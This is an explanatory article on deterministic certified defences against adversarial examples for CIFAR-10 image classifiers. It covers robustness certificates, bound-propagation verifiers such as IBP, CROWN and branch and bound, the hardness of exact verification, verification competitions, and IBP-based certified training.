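# Deterministic certified defences against adversarial examples on CIFAR-10

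## What a robustness certificate proves, and how certified accuracy is counted

A deterministic certified defence pairs an image classifier with a method of proof. Given an image, the method tries to prove, without sampling, that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's prediction. Such defences are meant to counter adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Researchers described these images in 2013 and have tried to build networks that resist them since.

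Much of that effort has used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Researchers train networks on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best accuracy on unaltered images at about 100%, but describe robustness on the same images as unsolved.

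### The size of a perturbation

Any statement about robustness needs a measure of how far the altered image lies from the original. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any one of the image's 3,072 pixel values. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All images within a distance ε of the original form a ball around it, and ε is called the perturbation radius. If an image had only two pixel values, the ℓ∞ ball would be a square and the ℓ2 ball a circle.

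Papers on ℓ∞ certificates usually report results at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and papers on ℓ2 certificates at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is one level of brightness. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to certify networks of realistic size, already uses both ℓ∞ radii, of which 8/255 is the usual one in research on attacks.

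| Norm and radius | As a decimal | Most that one value can change | Change if spread evenly over all values | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 0.008 | 2 levels | 2 levels | 0.435 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 1.739 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.141 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels | 0.141 |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 0.282 | 72 levels | 1.30 levels | 0.282 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 0.424 | 108 levels | 1.95 levels | 0.424 |

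An ℓ∞ radius lets the attacker change every value by the full radius. An ℓ2 radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker must change each value by less when changing more of them equally. With an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the attacker can change a single value by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each, since 36² = 1,296. With 108/255, the attacker can change 2,916 of the 3,072 values by two levels each.

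Certified accuracy in one norm is a poor guide to certified accuracy in the other, because converting a certificate between them loses much of its strength. If none of an image's 3072 values changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most 3072ε², so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√3072, or about 55.4ε. An ℓ2 certificate therefore needs a radius of about 0.435 to cover the ℓ∞ radius 2/255, slightly more than the largest customary ℓ2 radius, 108/255 (0.424). To cover 8/255 it needs about 1.74, roughly four times that largest radius. In the other direction, the smallest ℓ∞ ball that contains an ℓ2 ball of radius ε also has radius ε, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 yields an ℓ2 certificate at only 8/255, less than a quarter of the smallest customary ℓ2 radius.

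### From the margin to a certificate

For each image, a CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other nine, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct. If a picture of a horse gets 4.1 for "horse" and 2.6 for "deer", the next highest score, the margin is 1.5.

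Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, state verification as a minimisation problem. Write f_j(x) for the logit of class j on image x, and y for the correct class. The network is robust at x, within radius ε, if

min over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′) ] > 0.

In words, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive. A certificate is a proof of this inequality for one image, one network and one radius. Any provable lower bound on the minimum is enough if it is positive, so the verifier (the program that searches for the proof) does not have to find the exact minimum. Suppose the smallest margin is 0.8. A verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.3 certifies the image, while a cruder one that computes −0.5 fails to certify it, even though the image is equally robust in both cases.

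A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example inside the ball. It is complete if, given enough time, it fails to certify an image only when such an example exists. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an image, either the image is not robust or the bound was too loose. Li and colleagues call a verifier deterministic when its soundness holds with certainty, and probabilistic when it holds only with a chosen probability such as 99.9%. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the image, is probabilistic. Soundness also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

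Exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and the known complete methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, researchers set a time limit per image and count an image as not certified if verification doesn't finish in time.

### Three accuracies

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Three other figures measure accuracy under perturbation, each at a stated radius and norm. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved this. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack, meaning an algorithm that searches the ball for an adversarial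 example.

Every image that a sound verifier certifies is robust, and no attack confined to the ball can succeed on a robust image. So certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy, an ordering that *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) also sets out. Standard accuracy is at least as high as all three, because the ball includes the unperturbed image. Nobody can compute true robust accuracy in reasonable time for a network of useful size, unless certified and empirical robust accuracy happen to be equal.

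An image counts towards certified accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and certified as stable. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every input is stable at any radius, but its certified accuracy is 10% because only a tenth of the test images are cats.

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the gap between those two figures depends on how the network was trained. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 for a network trained with certification in mind, a gap of 3.28 points. Another network, trained only to withstand attacks, kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network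 may well be more robust than the first, but nobody has proved it.

### Attacks, and why accuracy under attack can mislead

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then takes a small step in that direction, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For ℓ∞ perturbations, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

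Adversarial training minimises the loss on images that PGD has just perturbed against the current network, rather than on the original images. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 for each training image, so an iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Because PGD may miss the worst point of the ball, the training loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as De Palma (2026) points out in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Adversarial training therefore gives good results against attacks but does not guarantee robustness.

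In 2018, a method called thermometer encoding exposed the weakness of judging a defence by attacks alone. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the nearly linear response that many researchers blamed for adversarial examples. They built an attack suited to the discrete code and, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), measured 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

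The encoding is a step function, flat almost everywhere, so its gradient carries no useful information. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) kept the encoding when computing predictions but used the slope of a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy from 80% to 30% with adversarial training, and from 50% to 0% without it. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%. The original results had included a warning sign, because adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the designers' direct attack did with full access to the defence.

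The network's true robust accuracy had never been above 30%, and the better attack only lowered the upper bound on it. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on unusable gradients of some kind, while the claims for adversarial training held. They also note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its designers have to show that no attack can succeed. The problem can also occur without a staircase function. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, a 2024 paper, reports 90.8% accuracy on a sample of CIFAR-10 images for a fully differentiable model whose true robust accuracy was under 20%.

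*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make evaluations depend less on the skill and effort of a defence's own designers. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a third gradient-based method, and a random search that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers and, in all but two cases, measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. AutoAttack has since become the usual source of empirical robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

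Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example, and later work justified their caution. In 2024, a defence that combined copies of the image at several resolutions kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced this to 11% on 100 test images with an attack designed around the defence's components. Their first version contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large, which the defence's designer discovered. Anyone can check for such errors by saving the perturbed images and measuring them.

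### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the inputs inside the ball. Brightening every pixel by 9/255 takes a picture out of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, though few people would notice the difference. Moving the picture one pixel to the left typically takes it much further outside the ball, because pixel values change sharply wherever the picture has an edge. Wong and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by naming perturbations beyond norm balls as one of the major challenges, and the usual benchmarks still do not include them.

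The proof also doesn't check that the label is correct. If a test image is mislabelled, a network that provably predicts the wrong label throughout the ball is counted as correct. Even when the label fits the original image, the right answer can change inside the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had perturbed at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of them. The study was small, and the perturbations came from attacks on an unusually robust network, which tend to affect people more. But a certificate covers every point in the ball, however rare, so the certified prediction is wrong somewhere if the right label changes at even one point. If the estimate is right, a classifier that agreed with people everywhere could not score much above 90% at this radius. The study gives no corresponding figure for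 2/255.

Outside a benchmark, the true label is unknown, so a verifier can prove only that the prediction is constant within a ball of radius ε around the image received. If an attacker has moved the image by no more than ε, the original also lies in that ball, so the attack has not changed the prediction, though the prediction may be wrong.

Certified accuracy is counted over a fixed set of 10,000 test photographs. As an estimate for similar photographs, a figure near 64% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a difference of a few tenths between two methods may not hold on new images. The figure does not estimate certified accuracy on other kinds of photographs, and each new image needs its own proof. The network will assign even a picture of a bicycle, which belongs to none of the ten classes, to one of them, and a verifier may well certify that the prediction is stable.

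## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

A ReLU network alternates between affine layers and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. A ReLU layer replaces each negative entry of its input with zero. Each entry corresponds to a neuron, whose value is called its pre-activation s before the ReLU and its activation z after it. The last affine layer produces the ten logits.

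Verification takes place after training, with the weights fixed and the image allowed to vary anywhere in the ball. For each of the nine wrong classes, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. This subtraction is affine, like the last layer, so the verifier merges the two before computing the bound. If all nine lower bounds are positive, the verifier certifies the image.

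Most of these methods were developed for ℓ∞ balls, which are boxes. For ℓ2 balls, researchers mostly limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. It's easiest to write each interval as a centre c and a radius r. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε. An affine layer turns them into

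c′ = Wc + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The radius needs absolute values because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction moves the output furthest, so no two contributions cancel. A ReLU layer turns an interval from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 on two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The centre of its pre-activation is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The pre-activation therefore lies between −0.7 and 0.3, and the activation lies between 0 and 0.3.

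IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough to use it inside a training loss. The interval for each output of a single affine layer is exact. The bounds become loose at the next layer, where IBP allows each neuron to take any value in its interval regardless of the others, even though they all depend on the same image. Mao and colleagues note that the error grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

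### A worked example

Take a network with one input x, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the margin

m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

For negative x the second ReLU is zero, so m(x) = 1.25 + x. For positive x the two copies of x cancel and m(x) = 1.25. The smallest margin is 0.25, at x = −1, so the network is robust.

IBP can't prove this. It bounds ReLU(x + 1) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, then combines the smallest value of the first with the largest value of the second to get a lower bound of 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75. No input produces both values, because the first ReLU is 0 only at x = −1 and the second is 1 only at x = 1.

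A bound that keeps x in the formula avoids the mistake. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. And x + 1 is never negative here, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. Putting these together,

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.25 + (x + 1)/2,

which is at least 0.25 for every x in the range. The proof succeeds, and in this case the bound is exact.

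The other remedy is to keep IBP and split the range at x = 0.

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | IBP lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 + 1 − 1 = 0.25 |

The lower bound on the margin is positive in both halves, so the margin is positive on the whole range. Modern verifiers use linear bounds first, then split where those bounds are too loose.

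### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

In the example, the pre-activation x + 1 is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. A neuron whose pre-activation is never positive always outputs zero. Both kinds of neuron are stable, and the verifier can treat them as linear functions without losing precision. The pre-activation x can have either sign, so its neuron is unstable. Verification is difficult because of unstable neurons. A larger perturbation radius widens every interval and usually makes more neurons unstable.

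For an unstable neuron with pre-activation s between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the tightest convex relaxation of the single neuron consists of three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of the neuron's output z against its input s, these bounds enclose a triangle. The true ReLU graph runs along the two lower edges, and the upper edge is the line used in the example, where l = −1 and u = 1. The triangle also contains points that the neuron can never produce, such as z = 0.5 at s = 0.

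A verifier can minimise the margin with a linear program whose constraints include these inequalities for every unstable neuron, the affine layers and the box. Solving one program for each wrong class of each image is slow for large networks, so most verifiers use a faster method.

### Backward linear bounds

CROWN starts from the output and works back to the image. It first writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. Since it needs a lower bound, it replaces each activation that has a positive weight with a line below the ReLU, and each one that has a negative weight with a line above it. The result is linear in the pre-activations, which are affine functions of the previous layer's activations, so CROWN substitutes those and repeats the process. At the input it's left with

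margin ≥ g · x + k for every x in the ball,

where g holds one coefficient for each of the 3,072 pixel values and k is a constant. The smallest value of the right-hand side over an ℓ∞ ball around the image x₀ is g · x₀ + k − ε(|g₁| + … + |g₃₀₇₂|). For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of g replaces the sum of absolute values.

Working backwards lets terms cancel before any interval is taken, as x + 1 and (x + 1)/2 partly cancelled in the example. But the lines depend on l and u for every unstable neuron. CROWN can find these values by treating each neuron as the output, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less, takes the values from IBP and runs the backward pass only once, for the final layer.

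The lower line leaves a choice. Any line z = αs with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. CROWN picks α by a fixed rule, but the best value depends on the rest of the network. Consider

q(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2, for x from −1 to 1.

The function ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1 equals 0.1 + |x|/2, so its minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is 0.1. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives a lower bound of 0.1 − |α − ½|. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.4, which is too loose to prove that the function is positive, while α = ½ gives exactly 0.1. α-CROWN treats these slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point without making the proof unsound.

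### Branch and bound

When the optimised bound is still negative, the verifier can split the problem using branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron with input s and considers two cases, s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. The ReLU leaves s unchanged in the first case and outputs zero in the second, so the neuron is exactly linear in both. The verifier then bounds the margin again in each case. A case with a positive bound is finished, even if it still contains unstable neurons, and the verifier splits the others further. It certifies the class difference once every case is finished. If it finds an allowed input with a negative margin, it stops because the image is not robust.

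In the worked example, splitting the neuron was the same as cutting the input range in half. With an image, the condition s ≥ 0 on a neuron deep in the network selects an irregular region of the box. Bound propagation needs a whole box, and ignoring the condition wastes information. For example, when x ≥ 0, q(x) = 0.1 + x/2. The minimum of this expression over the whole range is −0.4, but it occurs at x = −1, which the condition x ≥ 0 excludes.

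β-CROWN solves this with a Lagrange multiplier. In the case s ≥ 0, it subtracts βs from the margin, for some β ≥ 0. Wherever the condition holds, the subtracted term is not negative, so the new function is never above the margin, and its minimum over the whole box is a valid bound for the case. For q with β = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound rises to 0.1. The case s ≤ 0 works the same way with the opposite sign. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

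The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It usually attacks the image with PGD first, because finding an adversarial example rules out a proof of robustness. If the attack fails, it tries the optimised bounds without splitting, then branch and bound if those bounds are too loose. A graphics processor can bound many cases in parallel. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can instead use a mixed-integer solver, which assigns each unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1.

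Some verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons. This works well for controllers with five inputs or fewer, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Constraints that link neurons

The triangle relaxation describes each neuron on its own. Suppose two pixel values x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, after shifting and rescaling, and the margin is

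2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each pre-activation can reach 2, but they can't both do so at once, because they add up to 2x₁. The two activations together never exceed 2, so the true minimum is 0.5. But the triangle for each neuron allows an activation of 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the two can add up to 3, which gives a lower bound of −0.5.

Splitting solves the problem, but it takes three cases. If the first pre-activation is negative, the bound is 0.5. If it is positive, the bound stays at −0.5 until the verifier splits the second neuron as well. Adding one constraint, that the two activations sum to at most 2, gives a bound of 0.5 without splitting.

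MN-BaB, the verifier that Mao and colleagues use for their benchmark, adds such multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound. It handles them with multipliers, as β-CROWN handles its split conditions. α,β-CROWN has a similar component that adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that remove part of the relaxed set without removing any output the network can produce. The verifier has to balance the time spent on splitting against the time spent finding the constraints and optimising their multipliers.

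Semidefinite relaxations also keep track of products between neurons. They describe the ReLU z = max(0, s) exactly with the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, so the method collects the inputs, the activations and the number 1 into a vector v and works with the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of v. All the conditions are then linear in P, except the requirement that P has rank one, which means that it comes from a single vector. Dropping the rank requirement but keeping P positive semidefinite (wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w) gives a convex problem.

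The bound is often much tighter than the linear one, but P has almost 13 million entries for a network with 3,072 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tested the semidefinite verifier on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of digits, using a network with a single hidden layer of the same size. It certified 86.15% of the images but took an average of 329 minutes for each.

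Their own method, published in October 2026, keeps only selected products of variables, at most 32 per hidden layer in the main experiments. For each selected pair, it introduces new variables to represent the two squares and the product, and requires the square of the product to be no larger than the product of the squares. This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle with far less computation than a condition on the whole of P. On the same MNIST network, the method certified 52.31% of the images, compared with 12.31% for a linear relaxation, and took 0.31 minutes per image.

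On CIFAR-10, Maleki and colleagues compared the cone method with α,β-CROWN on 200 test images. They trained a convolutional network with 416,506 parameters in three ways for certification at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, then verified each version at 1/255 and 2/255. In these six comparisons, the cone method never certified fewer images than α,β-CROWN, and certified at most one percentage point (two images) more. The best result at 2/255 was 39.5%, which both verifiers reached and which matched the upper bound from PGD attacks.

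The small lead doesn't establish that the cone method is the stronger verifier. It took about 305 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, while α,β-CROWN took 120. α,β-CROWN was limited to 120 seconds for each property it checked and ran on an older graphics card with 12 GB of memory. With more time, its branch and bound search might have settled the remaining images. The cone method's improvement over the linear relaxation is clearer. On another CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.001 (about an eighth of 2/255), it raised certified accuracy from 2.00% to 41.02%. The fixed size of its problem also helps with memory. On two MNIST networks at an enlarged radius, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, while the cone method finished but certified no more than 8% of the images.

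### Why exact verification is hard

Branch and bound is complete because the splitting must eventually end. Once every unstable neuron has been assigned a case, the network is linear on the remaining region, and a linear program gives the exact minimum. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. A verifier that bounded 10,000 cases per second would need about 30 hours to check them all for 30 unstable neurons, and more than 3,500 years for 50. It rarely has to check them all, because a positive bound on a branch settles every case within that branch. How quickly the work grows in practice therefore depends on how tight the bounds are before much splitting.

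There is a reason to expect that no method can avoid exponential growth on every network: a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem known as 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for a list of variables so that every clause holds, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". Let each input xᵢ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½. Then build the margin from two kinds of term:

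- for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its three parts), where "not b" counts as 1 − b. With true-or-false inputs, this is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails.
- for each variable, xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The margin is never negative, and it's zero exactly when every variable is true or false and every clause holds. So an adversarial example, a point where the margin isn't positive, exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly decided robustness for every ReLU network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which nobody knows how to do.

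A proposed adversarial example, however, is easy to check by running the network on it. Problems that are as hard as 3-SAT and have easily checked solutions are called NP-complete. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use the related term NP-hard in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* because they treat verification as finding the exact minimum margin, which is at least as hard.

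No fast method can verify every network unless 3-SAT also has one, but this result concerns only the worst case. Networks trained on photographs don't have to encode hard 3-SAT problems, and many images are easy to certify. The result therefore doesn't establish how large a network anyone can verify in practice.

### The sizes that verifiers attempt

An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part the year before, on 25 sets. α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, and *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) lists it as the winner in each of the five previous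 years.

| Problem set (2026) | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
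| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 minutes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The CIFAR-100 row is the closest guide to CIFAR-10 because the images are the same size. The makers of ten of the 13 tools entered them on that set, which suggests that they consider networks of a few million parameters a reasonable target for about 100 seconds of work per problem. However, the table lists the sizes attempted, whether or not any tool solved them. A large network can be easy to verify if few of its neurons are unstable at the chosen radius, and the lattice network with 67 million parameters is well suited to input splitting because it has only two inputs. The transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers multiply varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

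One entrant, SuperSimple, uses only the steps that need less computation. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the problem. It finished ninth without using branch and bound.

In the competition, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one reporting a counterexample must produce it. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues tightened the check. The counterexample must now lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised. Rounding errors in the reference software can still change the verdict on inputs very close to the boundary.

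### Time-outs on CIFAR-10

With a limit of 600 seconds per image, verifying all 10,000 test images could take 69 days on one graphics processor. Networks trained for certification take much less time to verify because the verifier settles most images early. De Palma used this limit and reports less than 8 hours for such networks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, an average of under 3 seconds per image.

Mao and colleagues trained four seven-layer networks, using PGD and a stronger form of adversarial training at both ℓ∞ radii. For each of these networks, however, including the one mentioned earlier, MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ten images are a small sample. If a network's certified accuracy on the full test set were 20%, the verifier would still fail on all ten about one time in nine.

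De Palma tested a larger sample with another branch-and-bound verifier, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. For adversarially trained networks, the verifier certified six of the first 500 test images (1.2%) at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Yet the networks kept 73.26% and 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively, so a strong attack couldn't break most of the images that the verifier failed to certify at 2/255. Running the verifier on the full test set at 2/255 would take around 50 days if every image that survived the attack used its full 600 seconds.

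The size of the network isn't the obstacle here. De Palma certified 64.4% of the same 500 images at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255 for networks trained with IBP bounds in the loss, using the same architecture, verifier and time limit.

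## Training networks that bounds can certify

Training a classifier normally means adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Write m_j(x) for the correct class's logit minus the logit of wrong class j on image x. The loss is

L(x) = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j(x))),

where the sum runs over the nine wrong classes. It is close to zero when all nine differences are large and positive, and it rises roughly in line with the worst of them once that one turns negative.

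A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the ball, so training should minimise the worst case:

min over the weights of the average over training images of [ max over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x′) ].

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the image, and training would have to do it for all 50,000 images on every pass through the training set. Researchers therefore use an estimate of the maximum.

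An attack gives an estimate from below. It returns one point x_adv in the ball, and the loss there, L_adv, can't exceed the maximum. Bounds give an estimate from above. The loss falls whenever any m_j rises, so putting a lower bound for each of the nine differences into the formula gives a value at least as large as the worst-case loss. With IBP bounds, this value is L_IBP, and

L_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP.

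Unlike a low L_adv, an L_IBP below ln 2 (about 0.69) proves that the image is robust, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1 and all nine IBP lower bounds must be positive.

### Training on IBP bounds alone

Gowal and colleagues introduced IBP training in 2018. Each training step passes the centre and radius of the ball through the network, computes lower bounds on the nine differences, computes the loss from these bounds and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The adjustment can reduce the loss by raising the margin at the centre or by narrowing the intervals. An affine layer turns a radius r into |W|r, so narrower intervals require smaller absolute weights.

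Training is hardest at the start, when the intervals are enormous. If a neuron has n inputs and random, normally distributed weights of standard deviation s, its absolute weights add up to about 0.8ns, and the affine layer widens the interval by that factor. A ReLU then halves the average radius if the interval centres are as often positive as negative, so the two layers together multiply the radius by about 0.4ns. A common initialisation rule sets s to √(2/n), which makes this factor about 13.5 for a neuron with 576 inputs, as in a 3 by 3 convolution over 64 channels. Without normalisation, six such pairs of layers would widen an interval by a factor of about six million.

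In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) measured similar growth in practice. Most linear and convolutional layers widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100 before the ReLU could narrow them.

Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by increasing ε gradually, a phase known as the ramp-up. At ε = 0, the intervals have no width and L_IBP is the ordinary loss. The radius then grows to its target over many epochs, hundreds of them in the original method, so the network can adapt while the intervals are still manageable. During the ramp-up, training also moved from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss by minimising

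κ L(x) + (1 − κ) L_IBP(x),

with κ falling from 1 to ½ or 0.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues made the schedule much shorter with three changes:

- They choose the initial weights so that the radius stays about the same from layer to layer. In the calculation above, this means setting 0.4ns to 1, which for 576 inputs gives a standard deviation of about 0.004 instead of 0.059.
- They add a penalty during the ramp-up. It discourages intervals that widen from one layer to the next, and layers in which nearly all the neurons are active or nearly all inactive.
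- They put batch normalisation after every layer except the last. It shifts and rescales each neuron's pre-activation using the mean and spread of the current batch of images.

Training can easily reduce the IBP loss by making neurons inactive throughout the ball. This tightens the bounds because an inactive neuron's interval has zero width, but the neuron then carries no information about the image. Batch normalisation and the penalty on unbalanced layers both help keep neurons active. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed values, so it is an affine operation that the verifier can merge with the layer before it.

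Most later methods keep all three changes. For certification at 8/255, De Palma trains for one epoch on the ordinary loss, increases the radius over the next 80 epochs and stops training after 260 epochs. Many methods also penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which narrows the intervals directly.

Shi and colleagues set κ to 0 throughout because they no longer needed to mix in the ordinary loss. This may have been a mistake. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automatic search to choose the settings of several methods, including the first and last values of κ. For IBP training, κ was among the settings that mattered most on every benchmark, and the best networks were often trained more on the ordinary loss than is usual in recent work.

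### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, introduced as a training method by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, puts a tighter bound into the loss, computed from IBP intervals and a single backward pass. During the ramp-up, the method combines both bounds:

lower bound on m_j = (1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound,

with β falling from 1 to 0. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the loss never falls below the worst case. Training thus starts with the tighter bound and ends with plain IBP, which generally trains better networks because its loss is easier to minimise.

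The final value of β may need to depend on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues found that certified accuracy at 8/255 required a final β close to zero, while larger values worked better at 2/255.

Both methods produce networks that a fast verifier can certify, but with considerably lower standard accuracy. Müller and colleagues attribute the drop to over-regularisation. The IBP loss is much higher than the true worst-case loss, so training keeps narrowing the intervals on images that are already robust. Much of this narrowing is unnecessary if a branch-and-bound verifier will check the finished network, because that verifier can certify images whose IBP bounds are negative.

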